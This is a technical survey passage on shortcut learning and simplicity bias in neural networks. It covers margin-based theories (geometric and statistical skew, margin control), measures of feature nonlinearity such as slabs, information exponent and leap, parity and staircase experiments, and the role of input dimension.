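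The core feature has the same size in all four points, so none of them is a hard example. Among handwritten digits, some images lie much closer to the boundary than others, and a large group is more likely than a small one to include these hard images. The minority, meaning the examples in which the shortcut disagrees with the label, may therefore be easier to classify by the core feature than the majority.

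Suppose B = 1 and we add to the four points a hard majority example, whose core value is only 0.2y. A classifier that uses only the core feature now needs a weight of 5, which gives a margin of 0.2. If the classifier can use both features, the shortest solution must satisfy 0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 on the hard example and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 on the minority. This gives w₁ = 1.67 and w₂ = 0.67, with a margin of 0.56. The shortcut helps on the hard example and hurts on the minority, but the minority's core feature is strong enough to make up for it. When the shortcut reverses on a hard test example, however, the output becomes 0.33 − 0.67, and the classifier gets it wrong. If the training minority also contained a hard example, the maximum-margin solution would again put zero weight on the shortcut.

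Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. They measure it by the ratio κ. Its numerator is the length of the shortest core-only weight vector that gives the minority output margins of at least 1, and its denominator is the length needed for all the training data. For a shortcut of ±1, they prove, in simplified form, that its weight in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_shortcut ≤ 1/κ − 1.

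When κ is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers an output margin of 1 to −0.6 or less. When κ is 1, the upper limit on the weight is zero and the reliance on the shortcut disappears. The limits are loose between these two values of κ. In the example with the hard point, where κ is 0.2, the limits place the weight between about 0.1 and 4. The full theorem also requires either the shortcut's magnitude or the length of the core-only solution to be large enough. Magnitude can therefore affect the limit in realistic data, although it doesn't for the four points.

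The theorem assumes that larger datasets need longer weight vectors. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this for random features of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but to explain it they suggested only that larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. For neural networks, they found that the distance the weights moved from their starting values grew with the dataset under SGD with a fixed learning rate, but levelled off under Adam with a decaying one. The explanation is therefore less secure for networks than for linear models.

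Nagarajan and colleagues still found failures of the expected kind. In one test, they drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images, and the line's colour matched the class in half the training images. A ResNet lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy when this relation changed. In another test, they tinted 99.9% of cat and dog photographs bluish and the rest, about 20 training images, greenish. Accuracy on greenish test images fell by at least 20 points, even though colour carried no information about the animal. They attribute this drop to the difference between the colour channels, which is a copy of the picture in bluish images and a negative of it in greenish ones. A classifier can use the copy to widen its margin on nearly all the training data, but it then fails on greenish images.

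The same thing can happen without images. One experiment used training examples from a dataset for estimating obesity, selected so that use of public transport matched the label in 581 cases and contradicted it in 10. The maximum-margin classifier was right on 99.5% of test cases where transport use matched the label and 57.2% of those where it didn't.

### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can also rely on a shortcut that the maximum-margin solution doesn't use, because training stops too soon. Nagarajan and colleagues call this statistical skew, and it is the only kind of skew in the four points. Their theorem covers any dataset in which the core feature has the same distribution in the majority and the minority. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's then shrinks as 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that depends on p. Its upper bound has the form ln(p/(1−p))/ln t,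 which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. For the four points with B = 1, the ratio at t = 1,000 is 0.17 when p is 0.9 and 0.03 when p is 0.6.

Duplicating examples can test this separately from geometric skew, because copies change the gradients without changing the margin. Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each of 30,000 MNIST images, one with an added channel that agreed with the label and one with an added channel that disagreed. They then copied the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. A fully connected network trained on the enlarged set was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than one trained on the balanced set. A ResNet on CIFAR-10 showed the same difference. But even the CIFAR-10 network trained on balanced data was not completely robust, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that something specific to neural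 networks also contributed.

The two skews need different remedies. Sampling the minority more often removes statistical skew, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, speeds up convergence, but neither gives the minority the hard examples it lacks. For geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues propose scaling down the minority's margins during training so that the classifier treats those examples as harder. This requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

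### Noise that memorises the minority

A maximum-margin classifier can also rely on the shortcut when the core feature is equally strong in every example. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this by adding noise to the four points. Each input is (Bz, y, δ), where the shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise, and δ contains d − 2 independent standard normal values. The noise carries no information about the label, which the second coordinate still determines perfectly.

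Their first theorem concerns n training examples, of which k are in the minority. For large enough n, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature to the maximum-margin solution, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if three conditions hold:

- the minority is small, with k below n/10;
- the dimension d is at least C₁·k·log(3n);
- the magnitude B is greater than C₂·√(d/k).

The theorem establishes that suitable constants C₁ and C₂ exist without giving their values.

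The proof constructs a classifier that uses the shortcut for the majority and noise for the minority. Its weights on the noise coordinates are a small number γ times the sum of the minority's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A minority example's own noise is part of this sum, so it adds about γd to that example's output margin. For a majority example, the products of its noise with the minority's noise vectors have random signs and mostly cancel, which changes its margin by about γ√(kd). When d is much larger than k, the classifier can memorise the minority with little effect on other examples.

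This also needs little weight. A shortcut contribution of 1 needs a weight of only 1/B. It subtracts 1 from each minority example's output margin, so the noise must add 2, which takes weights of total length 2√(k/d). The squared length of the whole weight vector is therefore about 1/B² + 4k/d, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. With k = 10, d = 1,000 and B = 100, the length is about 0.2, so the margin is about five times as wide as the core feature's. The memorised noise doesn't help on new examples, so accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50% whenever the shortcut outweighs the core feature.

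Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. After 50,000 epochs, the model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so an excess of parameters can't be the cause of the test errors.

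The experiment fits the general argument but isn't a clear instance of the theorem. The minority has about 100 members, so even with C₁ = 1 the theorem would require a dimension of about 800. By the rough count above, the shortcut and the memorised noise together would need a weight vector of length 1.16, slightly longer than the one for the core feature. The classifier in the proof therefore doesn't explain this result by itself, and slow convergence may have contributed.

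Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut gets a positive weight under geometric skew. A positive weight doesn't necessarily cause errors, and Puli and colleagues give an example where the shortcut has one and test accuracy is still 100%. Their theorem is stronger in this respect because it compares the shortcut's contribution with the core feature's.

### Uniform margins

Maximising the margin constrains only the smallest output margin, so a classifier may have large output margins on the majority and small ones on the minority. Puli and colleagues propose making all output margins equal. In their data model, if there are more examples than dimensions, the only linear classifier with the same positive output margin on every example uses the core feature alone. Any weight on the shortcut would raise the majority's output margins and lower the minority's, and noise can't cancel the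 difference on every example at once.

They call their method margin control. It replaces the cross-entropy loss with one that falls until an example reaches a target output margin and rises beyond it. One version, spectral decoupling, comes from work on gradient starvation. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) + λ·f(x)².

With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at an output margin of about 1.2. If the shortcut pushes majority examples past this point, their gradients reverse and reduce the shortcut's weight. In the linear experiment, another version of margin control brought test accuracy close to 100%.

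Puli and colleagues compared four versions with ordinary training on three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA (with hair colour as the label) and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not). The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over two runs. "Group labels" means that they chose the training settings using information about the shortcut in a validation set.

| Dataset | Ordinary, group labels | Margin control, group labels | Ordinary, no group labels | Margin control, no group labels |
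|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every version improved on ordinary training in every comparison. But part of the gap depends on tuning, because the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues argue that large values of both keep margins from growing, as margin control does. Their proof also doesn't extend to the large networks in these tests. When a model has more weights than examples, many classifiers have uniform margins, and some may use the shortcut.

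### Evidence for and against margin as the cause

Researchers had usually used the maximum-margin result to explain why networks succeed. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) sets out the standard argument that gradient descent finds a large margin and that classifiers with large margins generalise well. This argument is compatible with Puli and colleagues' findings, because the usual guarantees concern new data from the same distribution as the training data. In their experiment, a classifier that follows the shortcut would be right 90% of the time on such data.

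Margin also explains why a network prefers one linear feature to another. In the data of Nagarajan and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues, the core feature and the shortcut are both linear, so a preference for linear features can't explain why the network favors one of them. Puli and colleagues add that learning simple features early doesn't by itself explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later.

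*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) describes how margin affects feature learning long before training reaches any limit. It studies a two-layer ReLU network trained on fresh examples. The core feature is whether two inputs have the same sign, which determines the label, and a third input is a linear shortcut. The network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Large output margins on the majority, where the shortcut agrees with the label, then shrink the gradients, and the core feature stays suppressed. As the dimension grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with roughly enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. This effect depends on the size of the output, not the distance to the boundary, so the result supports margin control more directly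 than it does the maximum-margin theorem.

The proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar held this share constant, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature without forgetting the shortcut. Large output margins may therefore suppress the core feature only temporarily, unless exceptions to the shortcut are very rare.

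Other results show that shortcut learning can occur without margin maximisation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses the problem in regression, where there are no classes to separate. It links a shortcut's simplicity to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, a measure close to signal magnitude. Lim and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, a very strong spectral decoupling penalty leads to the same boundary as squared-error loss. This boundary can still favour the shortcut.

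## Degree of nonlinearity

Two features that are both linear in the input can be ranked by magnitude or margin. Another group of theories ranks features by the rule that connects each one to the label. A feature is easy if its rule has a single threshold and hard if its rule switches back and forth between the classes. This comes closest to the everyday meaning of "simple", but theorists have defined it precisely in several ways, which can give different answers about which of two features is easier.

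### Pieces, degree, sensitivity and frequency

Shah and colleagues count the linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of a feature. Their standard hard feature is the k-slab, a coordinate whose values fall into k separate intervals, with the two classes alternating from one interval to the next. Separating the classes takes k − 1 thresholds, so a 3-slab needs two pieces and a 7-slab needs six. Paren points out that this number is hard to determine outside toy datasets. For example, it would be difficult to count the pieces needed to separate photographs of cars from photographs of trucks.

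Polynomial degree is easier to define when every input is +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) uses this measure and treats simplicity bias as a preference for low-degree terms. Sensitivity measures how much the output changes when the input changes. For ±1 inputs, the average sensitivity is the number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all examples.

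Sensitivity is a flawed measure for networks with continuous outputs, because doubling a network's output doubles its sensitivity without moving the decision boundary. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) point this out in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* and propose a measure based on frequency, which divides the network's sensitivity to coarse image detail by its sensitivity to fine detail. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, by making its activation function progressively smoother. In the ResNet-50 version, their ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an ordinary sensitivity score stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. By "low frequency" they mean coarse detail in the image, whereas other theorists mean that the function oscillates slowly as its input changes. A network could respond only to coarse brightness but in a highly nonlinear way.

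### The information exponent and the leap

The measures above describe a function without reference to training. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines a measure, the information exponent, that predicts how many examples a model needs to find a single hidden direction in its input. Suppose the label is f(z), where z is the input's position along that direction and follows a standard normal distribution. The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of f(z)·Heₖ(z) isn't zero, where Heₖ is the k-th Hermite polynomial. The first three are He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1 and He₃ = z³ − 3z, and they are uncorrelated with one another. The exponent is 1 if the label has some linear correlation with z, and 2 if it has none but does correlate with z².

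The exponent k matters because training starts with almost no information about the hidden direction. In N dimensions, a random weight vector has a correlation of about 1/√N with that direction, and the gradient towards it scales with this correlation to the power k − 1. With 10,000 dimensions, the correlation is about 0.01, so the initial gradient is 100 times weaker when k is 2 than when k is 1, and 10,000 times weaker when k is 3. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that online SGD, which uses each example only once, needs about N examples when k is 1, N log N when k is 2 and N^(k−1) when k is larger, up to logarithmic factors. When k is at least 2, SGD uses nearly all of these examples to reach a first noticeable correlation, and then progresses quickly.

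Ranking features by the exponent can reverse their ranking by number of linear pieces. Suppose the values of z are divided into bands of equal probability, with the classes alternating from one band to the next. With three bands and two thresholds, the label is symmetric about zero, so it has no linear correlation with z and the exponent is 2. With four bands and three thresholds, the two outer bands have opposite labels, and the label is correlated with z. The average of f(z)·z is 0.47, compared with 0.80 for a single threshold at zero, so the exponent is 1.

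The information exponent can also misleadingly reverse the ranking by frequency. It is 2 for cos(z) and 1 for sin(5z), so it ranks sin(5z) as easier. But the average of sin(5z)·z is only about 0.00002, and distinguishing that from zero would take more than a billion examples. The exponent describes how the number of examples needed grows with the dimension for a fixed function, so it doesn't reflect the size of the first nonzero term.

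Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the idea to functions of several hidden inputs. They write the function as a sum of products and add the products one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product introduces, using the order that makes this number smallest. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 4 because it introduces all four inputs at once. The "staircase" z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the same degree but a leap of 1.

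Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, apart from certain exceptional functions, online SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a function of leap L in d dimensions, and about d steps when L is 1. With d = 100 and constant factors ignored, this means 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the product. Kernel methods, including networks in the NTK limit, need at least about d^D examples, where D is the function's degree, or 100 million for either function. Abbe and colleagues prove part of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on normally distributed data. In a simulation that trained both layers at once, the error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next product.

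The table compares five small functions of ±1 inputs. The staircase label is the sign of z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, and XOR depends on whether two inputs have the same sign.

| Function | Linear pieces | Degree | Average sensitivity | Leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single input, z₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three inputs | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Staircase label on three inputs | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| XOR, z₁z₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
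| Product z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The majority vote has the same degree as the product of three inputs, although a single plane can compute the majority vote. XOR and the staircase label have the same number of linear pieces and the same sensitivity. XOR is easier when ranked by degree, but the staircase is easier when ranked by leap. The ranking by degree matches the ranking for a kernel method, which needs about d² examples for XOR and d³ for the staircase.

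Staircases also show that an easy feature can help a network learn a hard one. Once the network has found z₁, the product z₁z₂ contains only one unknown input. This helps because the terms share inputs and the target includes every term. In datasets for studying simplicity bias, the easy feature usually occupies separate inputs and already predicts the label, so learning it doesn't reveal the hard feature's inputs and leaves little error to correct.

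Later theorists have found ways to learn features faster than the information exponent predicts. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For f(z) = z³ − 3z, the information exponent is 3, but cubing the labels gives them a linear correlation with z, so the generative exponent is 1. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that the generative exponent is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. Which exponent applies depends on the details of training. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) identifies the learning rate as a crucial factor. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that the information exponent still determines the complexity of standard SGD with a correlation-based loss. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a similar refinement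 of the leap that is never larger than the original leap.

These refinements matter less for binary classification. If a label takes only two values, transforming it only shifts and rescales it, which can't create a correlation. The two exponents are then the same, provided the labels contain no noise.

### Why a 3-slab receives almost no gradient

In the simplest dataset of Shah and colleagues, a linear feature competes with a symmetric one. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first coordinate, x₁, equals y. The second coordinate, x₂, is a 3-slab. It is 0 when y is −1, and +1 or −1 at random when y is +1. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are noise. Either x₁ or x₂ alone determines the label.

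The average of y·x₁ is 1, but the average of y·x₂ is zero because positive examples with x₂ = +1 cancel those with x₂ = −1, and negative examples contribute nothing. A linear model that starts from zero weights therefore receives no consistent gradient for x₂. The label can still be computed from the square of x₂, as y = 2x₂² − 1.

A nonlinear hidden unit can respond to x₂² only if it already has some weight on x₂. Expanding the unit's response to second order gives a term proportional to w₂²x₂². The average product of w₂²x₂² with the label is w₂²/2, and its derivative with respect to w₂ is w₂. If w₂ starts near zero, the gradient at the first training step is therefore large for the linear coordinate and almost zero for the slab.

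Shah and colleagues calculate both gradients for a ReLU unit. Let v be the unit's outer weight, s the length of its weights on the noise coordinates, η the learning rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. As long as every example still contributes to the loss, and apart from sampling error, one step changes the weights by

Δw₁ ≈ ηv/2

Δw₂ = (ηv/4)·[Φ((w₁ + w₂)/s) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/s)].

The bracket is the difference between how often the unit is active on examples with x₂ = +1 and with x₂ = −1. If w₁ is zero and w₂ is 0.1s, the bracket is about 0.08, and the linear weight's update is about 25 times the slab's. Once w₁ grows to 3s, the bracket is about 0.0009 and the ratio is more than 2,000, because a unit with a positive w₁ is then active on nearly every positive example, whatever the value of x₂. Learning the linear feature thus weakens the slab's gradient inside each hidden unit, even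 before the network classifies any example confidently.

Their theorem follows from these formulas. After training, the linear weights are larger than the slab weights by a factor of √d, up to constant and logarithmic factors. When d is 10,000, √d is 100. The slab weights barely change from their starting values. The error on new examples is still close to zero, because the linear coordinate is enough to classify them.

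The result also holds when the linear coordinate has a much smaller margin than the slab. This is evidence against input-space margin as a general measure of how easy a feature is. A boundary that used both coordinates would be further from the training examples, but gradient descent doesn't reach it.

The theorem applies only when the first layer alone is trained, training lasts for a constant number of steps, and the loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). This loss is zero for any example with an output margin of at least 1. The proof stops as the outputs approach that margin, before any example reaches it, when little error is left to drive further learning. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the theorem leaves open whether a network trained with it for much longer would begin to use the slab.

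### The slab experiments

Shah and colleagues went beyond these limits. In one of their datasets, one coordinate was linear and the other 49 were 5-slabs. In another, one was a 5-slab and the other 49 were 7-slabs. A random rotation mixed the coordinates, so no single input corresponded to a feature. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on these data and then shuffled some of the features across examples. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced a ranking score from 1 (perfect) to 0.5 (guessing). Shuffling all of the complex features left the score at 1 and the raw outputs almost unchanged. The same happened in a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks were able to learn the complex features, reaching 100% accuracy on them when the simple feature was absent.

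The preference for 5-slabs over 7-slabs shows that this bias goes beyond a preference for linear features. A symmetric slab has no linear correlation with the label, however many intervals it has, so the lowest-order useful signal in both cases is in x². That signal weakens as the number of intervals grows. If the intervals are narrow, hold equal numbers of points and are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the average of x² differs between the classes by 1 for a 3-slab, 0.42 for a 5-slab and 0.26 for a 7-slab. The number of pieces may therefore predict the network's choice here because it is related to the strength of the second-order signal.

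Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. They moved 10% of the examples to random positions near zero on the linear coordinate, so that the best linear classifier was right 95% of the time. Each of the 7-slabs still determined the label perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached 94.0% to 94.9% test accuracy, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced this to about 50%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. Without the linear coordinate, the same networks learned the 7-slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100%.

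The networks in this experiment reached training accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear coordinate alone allows. The extra accuracy didn't carry over to test data, so the networks probably memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of using the 7-slabs. The linear classifier of Puli and colleagues similarly memorised noise to fit the exceptions to its shortcut.

Relying on one feature also made the networks' predictions easy to change. The margin of a classifier that averaged all d features would grow with √d, but a perturbation of fixed size was enough to change the networks' predictions. Shah and colleagues computed single perturbations that changed predictions on many examples, and more than 99% of each perturbation fell on the simplest feature. Neither adversarial training, which adds such perturbed examples to the training data, nor combining several networks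 made the networks use the complex features.

Shah and colleagues designed the stacked digits and vehicles as an image version of the same test, but the slab data are much stronger evidence about nonlinearity because the number of pieces is known for the slabs.

### Varying complexity and correlation separately

Qiu and colleagues control both the complexity of the shortcut and how often it agrees with the label. Their inputs are lists of ±1 values. One group of values determines the core feature, which always equals the label. A separate group determines the shortcut, which agrees with the label in a share p of the examples. The remaining values are noise. In some tasks both features are parities, which are products of input values and are harder to learn when they include more values. In others both are staircase labels. A typical parity task pairs a shortcut of 4 inputs with a core feature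 of 10, and a typical staircase task uses 7 and 14.

Simpler shortcuts and higher values of p both made the core feature slower to learn. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. Training time changed little as p increased up to a point, then rose sharply.

Two calculations help to explain this. The first compares the gradients at the start of training. If the shortcut is a parity of s of the n inputs and the core feature is a parity of c of them, the ratio of the shortcut's gradient to the core feature's is roughly (2p − 1)·n^((c−s)/2), ignoring constants. When both use the same number of inputs, this ratio is below 1 and the core feature has the stronger gradient. When the shortcut uses two fewer inputs and n is 50, the shortcut has the stronger gradient once p exceeds about 51%. A small difference in complexity can therefore outweigh a large difference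 in predictivity.

The second calculation applies once the network has learned the shortcut. The best output based on the shortcut alone is ln(p/(1−p)) in the direction the shortcut indicates. Under cross-entropy, the gradient then weights each agreeing example by 1 − p and each disagreeing example by p. The average weight is 2p(1−p), compared with 0.5 at the start, so the core feature's gradient shrinks by a factor of 4p(1−p). This factor is 0.84 when p is 0.7, 0.36 when p is 0.9 and 0.04 when p is 0.99, which fits the sharp rise in training time at high correlations. A simpler shortcut causes a longer delay because the gradient starts shrinking earlier.

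Some hidden units had large weights on the shortcut's inputs, while others gradually developed large weights on the core feature's inputs. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a unit with large enough shortcut weights gets no gradient at all on the core inputs. This happens because the shortcut inputs alone determine when the unit is active, which is similar to the reason for the 3-slab. Qiu and colleagues couldn't identify the units directly in image networks, so they retrained the last layer once for each feature. Few units had large weights both times.

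The shortcut units mostly survived after the core feature became dominant. The loss favors keeping them. When p is 0.9, the shortcut's best contribution to the output is ln 9, or 2.2, before the network learns the core feature. It falls to ½ ln 9, or 1.1, once the core feature's contribution is large, and doesn't fall any further. The same limit appeared in the four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues. When p is 0.6, the best contribution falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and in those experiments the shortcut became less readable over time.

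In the parity tasks, the network learned the shortcut well before the core feature, but in the staircase tasks it learned parts of both at once, because each staircase begins with an easy term. This difference affects a popular group of debiasing methods, which train a network briefly, treat the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut, and give those examples more weight in a second round of training. The methods identified the exceptions well in the parity tasks. In the staircase tasks, the overlap between the examples they selected and the true exceptions stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second round didn't improve accuracy on the worst group.

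Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the complex feature, unlike those of Shah and colleagues. This may be because Qiu and colleagues trained theirs on an unlimited supply of new examples, so the networks had no fixed set to memorise.

### One linear signal and one XOR-like signal

Theorists have recently analysed the smallest case of this competition, with a linear shortcut and an XOR core feature. XOR isn't especially hard to learn by itself. Glasgow (2023) proves in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that ordinary SGD on both layers of a ReLU network learns it from close to d examples, where d is the input dimension, whereas a network in the NTK limit needs about d². The first figure agrees with Abbe and colleagues' conjecture, since XOR has a leap of 2.

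LaBonte and Muthukumar add a linear shortcut to the same problem. Early in training, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR grow by similar percentages at each step. But the shortcut also gets a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √d, because it correlates directly with the label. This push puts the shortcut ahead at first without slowing XOR down. The shortcut suppresses XOR only later, when its large output margins shrink the gradients, as described earlier.

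This suppression of the core feature is temporary, but it lasts much longer when q, the share of examples that contradict the shortcut, is smaller. As the shortcut grows, the contradicting examples produce larger errors, and it stops growing when the average output margin reaches ln((1−q)/q). Qiu and colleagues derive the same output. In a simplified model of a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of 2q(1−q)·ln((1−q)/q). If it starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time when q is 10%, 84 units when q is 1% and 571 units when q is 0.1%, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

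Their proof for the full network doesn't cover a constant q, but in simulations with 100 dimensions and enough exceptions, several hidden units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The network's units split into separate groups for the two features, as Qiu and colleagues had found with longer parities.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a related problem with artificial images made of patches. An easy signal is a fixed pattern for each class. A hard signal is also a class-specific pattern, but it appears with a random sign, so it averages to zero like the 3-slab. A linear convolutional network is right exactly half the time on images that contain only hard signals, whatever its weights, while a two-layer ReLU network can classify every image correctly.

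Oh and colleagues first train the linear network, then use it as a teacher, with its predictions as labels for the ReLU network. With enough data, the ReLU network reaches almost no error on new images, so it must have learned the hard signal even though its teacher couldn't use it. It can do this because many images contain both signals, and the teacher labels those images correctly from the easy one. An easy linear signal therefore doesn't always prevent a network from learning a nonlinear one in the same image. But when they kept training in their experiments until the ReLU network reproduced all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, its error rose close to the teacher's.

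Their proof assumes not only that the easy signal is linear but also that its squared magnitude, multiplied by how often it appears, is sufficiently larger than the same quantity for the hard signal. In the kernel formula of Karkada and colleagues, a strong quadratic feature can likewise have a larger eigenvalue than a weak linear one. Nonlinearity can determine which power of the weights first carries a signal, but the strength of that signal also depends on its magnitude and how often it appears.

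## Input dimension

Some theorists consider a feature easy when a model needs only a small part of the input to use it. By this definition, a parity of ten inputs is harder than a parity of four because it depends on more of the input, although it is also more nonlinear.

In this literature, "dimension" can mean the total number of input coordinates (n), the number of coordinates that carry the feature (k), or the number of directions on which the learned function depends (r). A function depends on a single direction if one weighted sum of the inputs is enough to calculate it. A linear classifier that adds up 100 noisy copies of a signal therefore has k = 100 but r = 1.

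### Coordinates and directions

More relevant coordinates can make a feature easier or harder, depending on how they combine. Suppose noise flips each ±1 input with a probability of 10%. If five inputs carry copies of the same feature, their majority vote gives the right value 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single input. If the feature is instead the parity of five inputs, the noisy inputs give the right value only 66.4% of the time. Copies also speed up learning, as does making an object in an image larger, whereas each extra input to a parity raises its degree.

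Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained networks on both kinds of function and flipped some of the input bits at random. The typical transformer (the architecture behind most language models) came close to the best possible accuracy with 2,000 examples of a majority vote of 5 inputs out of 40. A large share of training runs failed on a parity of 4 inputs out of 20, even with 5,000 examples. The majority vote was easier even though it has more inputs in total and more relevant ones.

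Irrelevant coordinates also slow the learning of some features more than others. The leap rule of Abbe and colleagues implies that doubling n doubles the number of steps online SGD needs to learn a linear feature, but multiplies it by eight for a parity of four inputs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares the problem to finding which k of n switches control a lamp, when flipping any one of the k always changes the lamp's state. The examples look like random noise until the learner finds the right set. Irrelevant coordinates can also help a model memorise exceptions to a shortcut, as in the data of Puli and colleagues.

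How hard a feature is depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on n and k. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that about n² examples are enough to learn any function of a fixed number of ±1 inputs, if each input's average is shifted away from zero by a random amount. The shift gives the function a linear correlation with its inputs. For example, if each input of a four-input parity averages 0.5, the parity's covariance with each input is 0.09 instead of zero.

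The smallest number of directions that preserves the label can't explain why a parity is harder than a majority vote, because it is one for both. With ±1 inputs, one direction is enough for any function, since a sum with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a different value for every combination of inputs. For a parity, the unweighted sum of the relevant inputs is enough, because the label alternates as the sum rises.

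A preference for small weights can also lead a network to use more directions than it needs. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, studied two-layer networks that fit the parity of all d inputs with the smallest possible weights. A network that uses only one direction needs a total weight of order d^(3/2), because its output must swing up and down d times. A network that averages over many directions needs only order d. Each component handles the inputs that are balanced along its direction and outputs zero for the others. With 100 inputs, averaging reduces the total weight by roughly a factor of ten, ignoring constants.

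### Simplicity as a low-dimensional projection

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias by the directions a trained network uses. They split every input into its projection onto a small subspace and the remainder. The network has the bias if its output stays almost the same when we swap the remainder for another example's, and if a new model trained only on the remainders reaches high accuracy.

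The second condition excludes networks that use few directions but ignore nothing useful. For example, the classifier that adds up 100 noisy copies uses only one direction. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every copy, removing that direction leaves only noise, so the classifier doesn't have the bias.

Their main theorem concerns the feature-learning (or rich) regime, in which the hidden units change substantially during training. It assumes that the input coordinates are independent of one another within each class. One coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, and its absolute value is at least γ on every example, where γ ≥ 1. No single threshold on any other coordinate separates the classes, because each of these coordinates can be 0 in the negative class and either −1 or +1 in the positive class. At least one of these nonlinear coordinates still determines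 the label perfectly.

Under these conditions, a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer ends up depending only on the linear coordinate, however many nonlinear coordinates there are. This theorem assumes that training with cross-entropy converges and meets some technical conditions. The theorem of Shah and colleagues left open whether a network would start to use the slabs after much longer training, and in this setting it doesn't.

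The proof relies on the fact that such a network converges to the largest output margin for its total weight. In the hardest case, the linear coordinate equals the label and every other coordinate is a 3-slab, as in the simplest dataset of Shah and colleagues. For a hidden unit whose inner weights and bias have a fixed squared length of ½, the average response differs by 1 between the classes if all of that length is on the linear coordinate and the bias. If it is all on one nonlinear coordinate, the difference is 0.35, because the unit responds to only half of the positive examples. Spreading it over many nonlinear coordinates lowers the difference to about 0.28, because their random signs partly cancel.

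In the theorem, the network depends on a single direction because it uses only the coordinate that is linearly related to the label. Each ignored coordinate is also one-dimensional, so the theorem doesn't show that low dimension makes a feature easy.

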